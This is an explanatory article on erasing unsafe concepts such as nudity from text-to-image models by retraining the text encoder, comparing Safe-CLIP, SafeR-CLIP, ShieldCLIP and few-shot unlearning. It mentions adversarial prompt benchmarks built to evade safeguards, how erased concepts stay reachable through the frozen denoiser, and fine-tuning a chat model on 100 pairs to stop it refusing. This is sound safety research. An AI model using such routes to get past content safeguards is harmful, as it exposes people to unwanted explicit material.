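# Erasing concepts from text-to-image models by fine-tuning only the text encoder

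## How a text encoder steers an image generator, and how erasure is measured

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, copyrighted art and photographs of real people. Concept erasure means altering a trained model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a painter's style or a celebrity's face, but draws everything else as before. Developers could instead filter the data and retrain, but Fuchi and Takagi (2024) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* that this is costly and does nothing about models that already exist.

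Most erasure methods change the denoiser, the network that turns noise into an image. A smaller group retrains only the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, and leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. How much this can achieve depends on how the denoiser uses those numbers.

### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022 that works on compressed images. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued that generators working on raw pixels waste computation on detail that nobody can see. So they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and then reconstructs the image, and ran the generator on the grid. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also documents v1.4, the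 grid has one-eighth of the image's width and height, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell.

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adds special markers. A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each token, and these vectors pass through the text encoder, here the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder has twelve blocks. In each one, a self-attention layer mixes information between positions in the prompt, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The output, called the prompt embedding, is one vector of 768 numbers per token. Some models, such as *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, also use a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses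 only the token vectors.

That list enters the denoiser through cross-attention. At several depths inside the denoiser, each location in the image produces a query vector, and each token vector produces a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ scores how well each image location matches each token. The softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the values mixed in those proportions. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result in the same way, as a linear combination of text vectors weighted by their correlation with the image features. The denoiser never receives the words themselves.

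Generation starts from a grid of random noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in the grid, a sampling routine removes part of it, and the cycle repeats. CompVis ran 50 steps when it evaluated the model. Each step combines two estimates, one with the prompt embedding c and one with an empty prompt, ∅:

estimate(∅) + α · (estimate(c) − estimate(∅)).

This is classifier-free guidance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) explains that setting α above 1 amplifies whatever difference the prompt makes. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the grid into a picture. The text encoder runs once, at the start, and the denoiser uses the same embedding at every step.

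Rombach and colleagues had trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used a pretrained CLIP text encoder and kept it frozen, so the denoiser learned to generate images from CLIP's existing vectors.

### What retraining the encoder changes

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, write the whole model as

M(p) = G(τ(p)),

where p is the prompt, τ is the text encoder and G is everything downstream of it, which here means the denoiser with all its steps and the autoencoder's decoder. G also draws on random noise, so one embedding z leads to a range of possible pictures. For a given concept, each z therefore has some probability h(z) that the picture will show it. Retraining the encoder replaces τ with a new τ′. Because G stays frozen, h(z) stays the same at every point z, and all that training can do is send prompts to different points.

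Erasure works if prompts that name the concept now land where h is close to zero. It does no harm elsewhere if all other prompts land roughly where they did before. Take "a nude woman in a forest". The original encoder sends this prompt to a point from which G draws a nude, and an erased encoder should send it somewhere near the point for "a woman in a forest". The old point is still there. Anyone who reaches it, whether with an odd prompt that the erased encoder happens to send there or by supplying the vectors directly, gets the old kind of picture. (The split is a little less clean than the formula, since the empty prompt in the guidance step also passes through the encoder and retraining can shift its embedding too.)

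Self-attention spreads the meaning of "nude" beyond the vector for that word. Farashah and colleagues note that the output vectors for "woman" and "forest" differ between the two prompts, though both contain these words, because in the first prompt every layer passes information from "nude" to those positions.

How far a word's influence spreads through a prompt depends on the encoder. CLIP's text encoder has causal attention, as GPT-style language models do, so each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. In "a nude woman in a forest", the word "nude" changes the vectors for every later word and the end marker, but not for the opening "a". In "a woman in a forest, nude", the vectors up to and including "forest" would be identical to those of the harmless prompt "a woman in a forest", and only the later ones would differ. T5, which newer generators such as Stable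 Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use alongside CLIP, has bidirectional attention, in which every position takes in information from every other. In T5, "nude" therefore changes all the vectors, wherever it appears in the prompt.

A method that corrected only the vector at the word "nude" would therefore leave traces of its meaning in the neighbouring vectors, and the frozen denoiser could still respond to them. Some prompts describe the concept over a whole sentence without naming it, so they contain no such word to correct.

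### The case for editing the encoder

The text encoder is much smaller than the denoiser, with 123 million parameters against 860 million according to CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*. This leaves less to train and store, but doesn't guarantee faster training. Fuchi and Takagi erased Van Gogh's style in seven to eight seconds, compared with an hour for ESD, a widely used method that fine-tunes the denoiser. Their short training schedule probably explains more of the gap than the parameter count does, since they stopped after a few passes over four images and still had to run the frozen denoiser to compute the loss.

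An erased encoder also requires no extra computation during generation, since it has the same size and structure as the original. This is an advantage over methods that add components at generation time, such as GLoCE, which Farashah and colleagues report slows generation by about 20%. Fine-tuning the denoiser doesn't slow generation either.

One erased encoder might also work in many models, provided they use the same text encoder. Few different text encoders are in use, and Fuchi and Takagi observe that people who train community versions of a model often leave the encoder unchanged.

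The last argument concerns where a model keeps its visual knowledge. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) corrupted the words for an attribute, such as a style or an object, then restored the original activity of one layer at a time. In the CLIP encoder, only restoring the first self-attention layer brought the right picture back, whereas in the denoiser many scattered components contributed. They used this finding to build Diff-QuickFix, a closed-form edit of that single layer, and later authors cite it as a reason to work on the encoder.

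Fuchi and Takagi add that image fidelity should not suffer if the denoiser's weights are unchanged, although images may match their prompts less well. Fidelity could still suffer, however, because the denoiser learned to generate images from the original CLIP's embeddings, and a fine-tuned encoder could map prompts to embeddings unlike those.

### Measuring whether the concept is gone

The usual measure of erasure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts that still yield the concept:

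ASR = prompts whose image shows the concept / all test prompts.

Lower values mean better erasure. The metric's name includes the word "attack" even when the prompts are ordinary. Kim and Qi call the same quantity "erasure success rate", which is confusing because lower values still mean better erasure.

To decide whether an image shows nudity, most papers use NudeNet, a lightweight detector that looks for exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, count an image as nude if any relevant body part scores above 0.45. Farashah and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, except on one test set, where they also use 0.45. A lower threshold flags more images and so raises the ASR of every method. The ASR also depends on which body parts count. Lee and colleagues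 count only exposed breasts and genitals, male or female, on one set of prompts, and add buttocks and anus on the others.

NudeNet also makes mistakes, including false positives. To check its results, Lee and colleagues had a multimodal language model grade each image for safety from 1 to 5. RECE, a method that edits the denoiser, did about as well as their own method under NudeNet but worse under the language model's grades. A low ASR also doesn't show what the model drew instead. When Farashah and colleagues tested the erasure of celebrities, they found that some methods succeeded partly because they produced images with no face.

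The test prompts come from a few shared collections. I2P consists of 4,703 prompts by real users, spread over seven categories of inappropriate content. The users didn't write them as attacks, and most of them produce no nudity even in the unedited model. Ring-A-Bell, MMA (short for MMA-Diffusion), P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk supply adversarial prompts, which researchers have optimized to make a model generate the concept despite safeguards. In a black-box test the attacker has no access to the erased model, while in a white-box test the attacker has its weights and can tailor the prompts to it, which makes the test harder. The same name can appear in both settings. For example, Farashah and colleagues run Ring-A-Bell and MMA both ways.

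The ASR of the unedited model gives the starting point for each test.

| Test set | Prompts | ASR of unedited v1.4, Farashah and colleagues | ASR of unedited v1.4, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 from real users | not reported as ASR | 17.80% |
| Ring-A-Bell | adversarial; Lee and colleagues use three prompt lengths (16, 38 and 77) | 98.13% | 95.79%, 95.79%, 89.47% |
| MMA | adversarial; 1,000 in Lee and colleagues | 93.20% | 67.90% |
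| P4D | adversarial | 86.40% | not used |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | adversarial; 142 in Lee and colleagues | white-box test only | 78.17% |

An ASR of 1% on I2P is thus a much smaller achievement than 1% on Ring-A-Bell. In the MMA row, both teams tested the same model on prompt sets with the same name and used the same NudeNet threshold, but their results differ by 25 percentage points. On UnlearnDiffAtk, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an ASR of 100% for the unedited model, while Lee and colleagues report 78.17%. Yet the two papers nearly agree on ESD, at 73.24% and 74.65%. Comparisons between methods are safest when one team ran all of them under one protocol.

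### Measuring what else has changed

Researchers check whether a model still draws ordinary things by generating pictures from the captions in COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs, and reporting two numbers.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. Lower is better, but the value depends heavily on the set-up. For the same erased encoder, Farashah and colleagues report an FID of 13.96 with 5,000 captions and 46.50 with 1,000. The reference set also seems to vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues list an FID of 16.7 for unedited Stable Diffusion, so their reference set cannot be that model's own output. Farashah and colleagues leave that entry blank, which would make sense if they use the unedited model's images as the reference.

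The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt by comparing their CLIP embeddings. A higher score is better. Some authors multiply it by 100, so the 31.45 that Farashah and colleagues report for unedited v1.4 is practically the same as the 0.315 in Lee and colleagues.

FID and CLIP score are both coarse measures. When Podell and colleagues asked people to pick the best picture from four models, SDXL with its refinement stage won 48.44% of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 7.91%, but neither measure reflected the improvement. TIFA is a finer test that uses separate questions to check the objects, counts, colours and relations in each picture. The CLIP score is also a poor guide to erasure. When Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower, pictures from prompts naming it scored 0.111 with ESD and 0.212 with their own method. Judged by eye, both methods had removed the Eiffel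 Tower. ESD scored lower because its pictures were unrelated to the prompt, while those from Fuchi and Takagi's method still showed some kind of tower.

Body-part detectors cannot help with artistic styles, so researchers often use LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images. They generate a picture from the same prompt before and after erasure and measure how much it changed. The distance should be large when the prompt names the erased artist and small when it names another artist. Farashah and colleagues subtract the distance for other artists from the distance for the erased artist to get a single score. But a large distance for the erased artist shows only that the picture changed, and the new picture could be just as close to that artist's style.

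## Safe-CLIP: sending unsafe prompts to safe embeddings

The most direct way to train an erased encoder is to collect pairs of captions like "a nude woman in a forest" and "a woman in a forest", and pull the embedding of each unsafe caption towards the original embedding of its safe counterpart. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi et al., 2023) did this for twenty categories of content at once, including nudity, violence, hate, drug use and theft.

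CLIP's text and image encoders map captions and pictures into one shared space, which other systems use to search for images or describe them. Poppi and colleagues retrained both encoders because image generation was not their main concern, though Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder.

### The ViSU data

The team had no dataset of matched safe and unsafe captions, so they generated one called ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe). It holds 165,000 quadruplets, each with a safe caption, a safe image, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The safe captions and images come from COCO. To write the unsafe captions, the team fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on only 100 hand-checked pairs, which was enough to stop it from refusing. GPT-3.5 classified 9.3% of the original model's rewritten captions as unsafe, compared with 75.0% of the fine-tuned model's.

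Many of these captions had little to do with the safe caption they started from, so the team added a round of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs where one is marked as better. Human raters usually do the marking. Here a formula did it:

score = similarity(unsafe caption, safe caption) + unsafe(unsafe caption).

CLIP's own text encoder provided the similarity, and GPT-3.5 provided the other term, a score of 0 or 1. The share of unsafe captions rose to 79.1%. A version of SDXL tuned for explicit content then generated an image for each caption.

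The generated data is noisy. When 20 people reviewed 1,000 quadruplets, they rated 89.6% of the supposedly unsafe captions as unsafe, but only 73.2% of the supposedly unsafe images. They found the two captions coherent with each other in 82.8% of cases. Safe-CLIP's training still treats every generated caption and image as unsafe.

### The target and the four losses

As before, let τ be the original text encoder and τ′ the retrained one. Let φ and φ′ be the original and retrained image encoders. For a caption s* with unsafe content, Poppi and colleagues want

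τ′(s*) ≈ τ′(clean(s*)) ≈ τ(clean(s*)),

where clean(s*) is the same sentence without the unsafe content and ≈ means high cosine similarity, so that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The left half of the condition makes the unsafe content irrelevant to the embedding. The right half keeps harmless sentences where the original encoder put them. Training doesn't require anyone to build the cleaning function. In ViSU, the cleaned version of s* is simply the COCO caption s that the language model started from.

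All four losses use one of two ingredients. For lists of vectors a and b from a batch of N examples, the cosine loss is

D(a, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ).

It falls as each vector aligns with its partner and pays no attention to the rest of the batch. The contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, is

C(a, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/κ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)/κ) ) + log( e^(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/κ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(aⱼ, bᵢ)/κ) ) ],

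with a constant κ that sets how sharply it separates near from far. It falls only if partners are more similar to each other than to everything else in the batch, so it pushes mismatched vectors apart as well as pulling matched ones together. CLIP's original training used a loss of this kind. With x for the safe image and x* for the unsafe one, the four losses are:

| Loss | Term for the text encoder | Term for the image encoder |
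|---|---|---|
| Contrastive redirection | C(τ′(s*), φ(x)) | C(φ′(x*), τ(s)) |
| Cosine redirection | D(τ′(s*), τ(s)) | D(φ′(x*), φ(x)) |
| Cosine preservation | D(τ′(s), τ(s)) | D(φ′(x), φ(x)) |
| Contrastive preservation | C(τ′(s), φ(x)) | C(φ′(x), τ(s)) |

The redirection losses move an unsafe caption's embedding towards the embeddings of the safe image and the safe caption. The preservation losses keep the embeddings of safe captions in place, since redirection alone would move them too. Training minimizes a weighted sum of all four losses.

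Every term in the table compares a retrained encoder with a frozen one, so no term compares τ′ with φ′. The text encoder would therefore be essentially the same if the image encoder were never trained. The generated unsafe images don't appear in the text encoder's column either. For Stable Diffusion, then, Safe-CLIP's training data effectively consists of the captions and the original COCO photographs, and errors in the generated images do no harm.

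Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with low-rank adapters, which replace a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. They trained only A and B, which saves memory and limits how much each weight matrix can change. After training, they added BA to W, so the finished encoder has no extra parts. The group's code repository, aimagelab's *Safe-CLIP* (2023), provides finished encoders for several CLIP sizes, including the ViT-L/14 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses.

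### One vector in training, many in use

The losses compare one vector per caption with one vector per image. CLIP computes the caption's vector, called the pooled vector, from the output at the prompt's end marker. Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, uses only the token vectors.

This mismatch could weaken erasure. The losses don't directly constrain the final vectors for "nude", "woman" and "forest". Training can move the pooled vector to its target by stopping information from passing from "nude" to the end marker in the later blocks, while the vector at "nude" barely changes. Cross-attention could then still pick up the nudity from that position.

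Two things should reduce the effect of this mismatch. The adapters change weights that every position shares, so the other token vectors move as well, though the losses don't control where. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also pads a short prompt to 77 positions with copies of the end marker, and their vectors probably shift much like the one the losses control. If so, most of the vectors the denoiser reads for a short prompt would be close to the one Safe-CLIP trained. Poppi and colleagues didn't compare their losses with a version that acts on the token vectors, so we can only guess how much the mismatch weakens the method.

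Safe-CLIP's retrieval tests suggest that even the pooled vectors often fall well short of the target, which is to encode unsafe captions as if they were safe. The tests used unsafe captions as queries against a mixed pool of safe and unsafe images. Fine-tuning clearly improved retrieval of the matching safe image, which came first for 8.0% of queries, up from 2.0% with the original CLIP, and was in the top twenty for 58.0%, up from 33.2%.

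### Results in Stable Diffusion

Poppi and colleagues swapped the retrained text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated five images per prompt. They checked each image with NudeNet and with Q16, a classifier that covers a wider range of disturbing content, so their rates of unsafe images are not comparable with those from tests that count only nudity.

Safe-CLIP reduced the share of unsafe images from 26.2% to 3.6% on the ViSU test prompts, a relative drop of about 86%. On I2P, the collection of real users' prompts, the share fell from 35.7% to 22.2%, a relative drop of about 38%. For the sexual prompts alone, it fell from 24.4% to 4.1% on ViSU and from 24.8% to 15.9% on I2P.

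Part of the gap comes from a difference in prompt style. The same language model wrote the unsafe captions for both training and the ViSU test, basing them on COCO captions, which plainly describe everyday scenes. I2P prompts are full of words that people add to get better pictures from an image generator, such as "realistic", "detailed" and "portrait". The training data contained no prompts like these.

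Another, deeper reason is probably that many I2P prompts lead to unsafe pictures without containing anything that reads as unsafe. GPT-3.5 judged only 13.9% of them to be unsafe, compared with 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe captions, yet the unedited model drew unsafe pictures more often for I2P. Safe-CLIP trains the encoder to discount unsafe content in a sentence, but these prompts contain little to discount, so even a perfect "cleaned version" of one might be identical to the original.

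The I2P result still compares well with ESD, which fine-tunes the denoiser. On the sexual I2P prompts, 15.9% of images were unsafe with Safe-CLIP, against 17.7% with a version of ESD trained to remove nudity. On the sexual ViSU prompts, the figures were 4.1% and 8.6%. The overall averages favour Safe-CLIP by more, but they include violence and other content that this version of ESD was not trained to remove.

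Image quality appeared to drop only slightly. On 30,000 COCO captions, FID rose from 14.7 to 15.7 and the CLIP score fell from 0.266 to 0.259. But the preservation losses protected this kind of text. On captions from LAION-400M, a large set of web images, the CLIP score fell somewhat more, from 0.272 to 0.261.

### Combining Safe-CLIP with safety guidance

An erased encoder can be combined with safeguards that act during sampling. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), for example, steers each denoising step away from a fixed list of unsafe concepts and has weak, medium and strong settings. A simpler safeguard is a negative prompt, which names things the picture should not contain. Poppi and colleagues tested both with and without Safe-CLIP, in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Version 2.0 uses a larger CLIP encoder, which they retrained for the test. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images on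 I2P.

| Other safeguard | v1.4 | v1.4 with Safe-CLIP | v2.0 | v2.0 with Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 22.2 | 36.9 | 17.2 |
| Negative prompt | 24.4 | 18.9 | 28.3 | 13.7 |
| SLD-Weak | 25.6 | 19.8 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| SLD-Medium | 17.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| SLD-Strong | 13.5 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 16.6 |

Safe-CLIP helps less as the guidance gets stronger, and with SLD-Strong in version 2.0 it makes the results worse. There, the rate for sexual prompts more than doubles, from 5.6% to 11.8%. In version 1.4, adding Safe-CLIP to SLD-Medium also raises the rate for sexual prompts, from 8.9% to 11.9%, though the average barely changes. On ViSU's own prompts, Safe-CLIP lowers the rate in every combination, including with SLD-Strong in version 1.4, where it falls from 5.6% to 1.8%.

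Poppi and colleagues suggest that strong guidance doesn't combine well with the altered embedding space. A more specific explanation is that SLD uses the model's text encoder to encode the list of unsafe concepts it steers away from. With Safe-CLIP installed, that list is presumably encoded closer to safe embeddings, so the guidance has less effect. The version 2.0 figures fit this explanation well, since adding SLD to Safe-CLIP changes the result by no more than about one percentage point at any of the three settings. In version 1.4 the guidance keeps more of its effect, perhaps because Safe-CLIP redirected that version's encoder less thoroughly.

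SLD-Strong alone also beats Safe-CLIP alone on I2P, in both versions, but it degrades ordinary images more, with an FID of 19.2 on COCO and a CLIP score of 0.239.

### SafeR-CLIP: the nearest safe target

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, criticized Safe-CLIP for weakening CLIP's general abilities. They tested zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels an image by finding the category name with the most similar embedding. Average accuracy over eleven datasets dropped from 74.3% to 52.2% after Safe-CLIP's training. Fine-tuning on ViSU's safe pairs alone, with only the preservation losses, lowered accuracy to 67.3%, so moving unsafe content does not account for the whole drop.

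They trace the remaining loss to two features of Safe-CLIP. The first is that the pairs in ViSU are often poor matches. For example, an unsafe caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit, so moving the embedding from one to the other changes far more than its safety. The second is the contrastive redirection loss, which makes this worse by pushing the unsafe caption away from every other safe image in the batch, including any that would have been a better target, such as an image of a child at a table.

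SafeR-CLIP replaces the fixed partner with the nearest safe caption in the whole dataset:

ŝᵢ = the caption sⱼ that maximizes cos(τ(sᵢ*), τ(sⱼ)).

For the gun caption, this picks one about a kid sitting at a table with some food. The image x̂ᵢ that belongs to ŝᵢ replaces the old safe image. The team also dropped the contrastive redirection loss in favour of one with a single opponent, the unsafe image that goes with the caption:

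(1/N) Σᵢ log( 1 + exp( cos(τ′(sᵢ*), φ(xᵢ*)) − cos(τ′(sᵢ*), φ(x̂ᵢ)) ) ).

This loss is large when the unsafe caption is still closer to its unsafe image than to the safe one, and it does not involve any other safe images. Unlike in Safe-CLIP, the generated images influence the text encoder. The preservation losses and the cosine redirection loss remain, with ŝᵢ as the redirection target. Training begins with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds the harder pairs over the next two epochs.

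Classification accuracy recovers to 60.2%, eight points above Safe-CLIP but still well below the original. Yousaf and colleagues added their changes one at a time, and most of the gain came from the new loss rather than the new targets:

| Version | Zero-shot accuracy | Unsafe caption retrieves its safe image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP, retrained | 52.2% | 14.5% |
| with the single-opponent loss | 56.4% | 28.0% |
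| with nearest safe targets as well | 58.6% | 27.9% |
| with easy pairs first as well | 60.2% | 27.9% |

The improvement nearly disappears in image generation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated unsafe images for 16.0% of I2P prompts with SafeR-CLIP and 16.1% with the version of Safe-CLIP that Yousaf and colleagues retrained. On ViSU, the rates were 4.3% and 4.4%. Adding SafeR-CLIP to SLD-Strong lowered the I2P rate only from 12.1% to 12.0%, so it still adds little to strong guidance.

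The 16.1% for the retrained Safe-CLIP is Yousaf and colleagues' average over the seven I2P categories, and the same average of the original paper's figures is 24.0%. Yousaf and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller, which may have made the erasure more effective. Some of the difference also comes from the counting, because they applied only NudeNet to the sexual prompts and only Q16 to the others, while the original tests combined the two.

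*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) also tries to preserve CLIP's knowledge. Instead of erasing unsafe content, it keeps it in a separate region of a curved space from safe content, so the model can still tell them apart. According to Yousaf and colleagues, such spaces don't currently work with existing downstream systems, which rules out simply swapping the model into Stable Diffusion.

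### ShieldCLIP: redirecting only what is unsafe

The most recent successor, *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), comes from the group behind Safe-CLIP. It starts from the fact that a language model asked for an unsafe caption doesn't always write one, and an image generator given an unsafe caption doesn't always draw an unsafe picture. For example, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. Safe-CLIP redirects all of these generated captions and pictures, whether or not they are unsafe.

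ViSUv2 is a new dataset of 195,000 quadruplets based on COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. A newer Llama model wrote the unsafe captions around 578 specific concepts in 28 categories. Each caption used one concept drawn at random from the 50 most similar to the original text, which keeps the rewritten scene plausible. Llama then labelled every generated caption, and NudeNet with Q16 separately labelled every generated image. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, human majority votes agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels.

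The labels decide what training does with each pair. These are the four cases as they affect the text encoder:

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | Targets for the caption's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | the real caption's original embedding; the unsafe image's embedding, which is moving too |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | the original embeddings of the real caption and of the generated image |
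| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | its own original embedding |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | its own original embedding and that of the generated image |

The second row uses cases where an unsafe caption happens to yield a harmless picture. That picture shows what a safe version of the same scene looks like, so it makes a natural target. In the first row, the added term keeps an unsafe caption and its image matched while both move to safer positions. This term involves both retrained encoders, so the text encoder's result now depends on training the image encoder alongside it.

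Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues point out that treating everything generated as unsafe would mishandle 47.7% of the pairs. The problem is smaller for the text encoder. Safe-CLIP's losses for the text encoder never use the generated images, so only the safe captions, which make up 17.2%, would be treated wrongly.

Safe-CLIP greatly reduces the share of unsafe images. The next table gives this percentage for the team's own tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, again measured with NudeNet and Q16 together.

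| Text encoder | I2P | ViSUv2 | MMA | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 38.1 | 25.4 | 41.7 | 62.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

On I2P, ShieldCLIP removes nine in ten unsafe images, whereas Safe-CLIP left more than half. ShieldCLIP is only slightly ahead of DES, which also retrains the text encoder and reached 3.9% in the same test. The MMA and Ring-A-Bell tests are black-box, so the 0.0% is weak evidence of how ShieldCLIP would fare against an attacker who has its weights. The method also works in SDXL, where retraining both text encoders cut the I2P rate from 33.6% to 4.6%. Safe-CLIP was much closer to ShieldCLIP there, at 8.2%.

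NudeNet and Q16 had helped label the training data, so good scores from them might only reflect their biases. The team therefore also checked the same images with LlavaGuard, a safety classifier based on a multimodal language model. It found unsafe content in 24.8% of the original model's I2P images, 11.5% with Safe-CLIP and 1.8% with ShieldCLIP, so the good scores were not just a result of those biases. Twenty people also compared pairs of images without knowing which method had produced each one. With ties split evenly, they preferred ShieldCLIP to Safe-CLIP 88.1% of the time for safety and 76.5% of the time for keeping the prompt's harmless content.

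To separate the effect of the data from that of the new losses, the team trained both methods on both datasets. The rates are again for I2P:

| | Trained on ViSU | Trained on ViSUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP's losses | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP's losses | 7.4% | 3.5% |

Either change alone removes most of the unsafe output that remained with Safe-CLIP. Better captions cut the rate by almost two-thirds, so Safe-CLIP's weak result on real users' prompts was not an inherent limit of its losses. ShieldCLIP's losses also use one vector per caption, yet it lowers the rate in the table to 3.5%. Training on the pooled vector therefore doesn't by itself prevent strong erasure on ordinary prompts, despite the mismatch between pooled and token vectors.

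The mismatch may matter more for image quality. In the same team's tests on COCO captions, SafeR-CLIP had an FID of 25.4 and a CLIP score of 0.228, much worse than Safe-CLIP's 15.7 and 0.259. Yet SafeR-CLIP classified images more accurately on all six datasets tested. Classification depends on pooled vectors and image generation on token vectors, so an encoder can preserve one and damage the other. Yousaf and colleagues had found SafeR-CLIP marginally better than Safe-CLIP on harmless prompts, with CLIP scores of 0.234 and 0.231, but they used different prompts and their own retrained Safe-CLIP.

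ShieldCLIP reduces image quality and prompt matching somewhat more than Safe-CLIP does, with an FID of 17.8 and a CLIP score of 0.255. Putting more weight on the preservation losses improved FID to 15.1 and the CLIP score to 0.258, but raised the share of unsafe images on ViSUv2 from 1.0% to 3.3%. That setting roughly matches Safe-CLIP's image quality with about half as many unsafe images. Removing the contrastive losses and keeping only the cosine ones raised FID to 80.3 and lowered the CLIP score to 0.096. Only 2.8% of the images were unsafe, but they had largely stopped matching their prompts.

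## Few-shot unlearning: raising the loss on a handful of images

Safe-CLIP pairs every unsafe caption with a safe one to move towards, which takes a large dataset. Fuchi and Takagi used only four photographs of the thing they wanted to erase. They captioned the photographs with its name and changed the text encoder so that these captions became less useful to the frozen denoiser. The method uses no safe captions, retain set or target embedding, and training takes only eight or ten updates.

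### The training loss and its reversal

Stable Diffusion's denoiser learned from a simple task. The developers took a captioned image, compressed it, added random noise ε at a random strength t, and trained the denoiser to estimate ε from the noisy grid x_t and the embedding of the caption y. The loss is the squared error of that estimate ε̂, averaged over images, captions, noise and strengths:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, τ(y))‖².

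A caption narrows down what the noisy image could be, so a good embedding lowers the loss.

Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers L. Fuchi and Takagi froze the denoiser and moved only the encoder's weights w, in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, with step size η, the update is

w ← w + η ∇L.

The gradient ∇L passes back through the frozen denoiser to the encoder, so it reflects how the denoiser responds to each change in the embedding. The captions for each update came from a list of short templates such as "a photo of a clean ..." or "a dark painting in the style of ...". The team trained the feed-forward networks in all twelve blocks and the self-attention layer in the last block, which together have about 59 million weights, almost half of the encoder.

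The idea of raising the loss instead of lowering it came from work on language models. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) raised the usual training loss on passages that a model had memorized. They found that larger models forgot these passages with little or no damage to their general abilities.

### Why training has to stop early

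Ordinary training lowers a squared error that cannot fall below zero, but raising the error has no comparable stopping point. The loss can't grow forever, because Stable Diffusion's encoder ends with a normalization step that keeps each token vector within a fixed range. But the loss is highest where the denoiser's estimates are most wrong, and there is no reason to expect sensible pictures there.

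The loss also has no term for any other prompt, although every prompt passes through the same 59 million weights. The number of updates must therefore be large enough to remove the concept but small enough to leave everything else alone. Fuchi and Takagi chose four passes over the images for proper nouns and five for common nouns. With four images in batches of two, these take eight and ten updates respectively.

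Language models can collapse without such a limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a "catastrophic collapse" in which a model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero, while forgetting improves only briefly before it gets worse too. Each step can shift the model's output by a constant amount, so the damage doesn't level off. In *QR-Erase* (2026), loss reversal likewise left a language model with a utility of 0 on TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. The same paper reports far better results when loss reversal was used to remove arithmetic, so the method doesn't always cause collapse.

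To decide when to stop, Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once the model predicted and reproduced it no better than an average text it had never seen. Fuchi and Takagi's schedule has no equivalent check, and their results suggest it needs one. Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower disappeared early in training, but the banana lasted until the end of the fifth pass. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that common nouns are harder to remove because they appear more often in the training data. Someone erasing a new concept would have to look at generated images to find the right number of passes.

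Another remedy is a loss that flattens out. For a language model, the loss in *Negative Preference Optimization* is

−(2/β) E log σ( −β log( P(answer) / P₀(answer) ) ),

where P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the unwanted answer, P₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. As P falls towards zero, the loss approaches zero and the updates fade. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making unlearning more stable.

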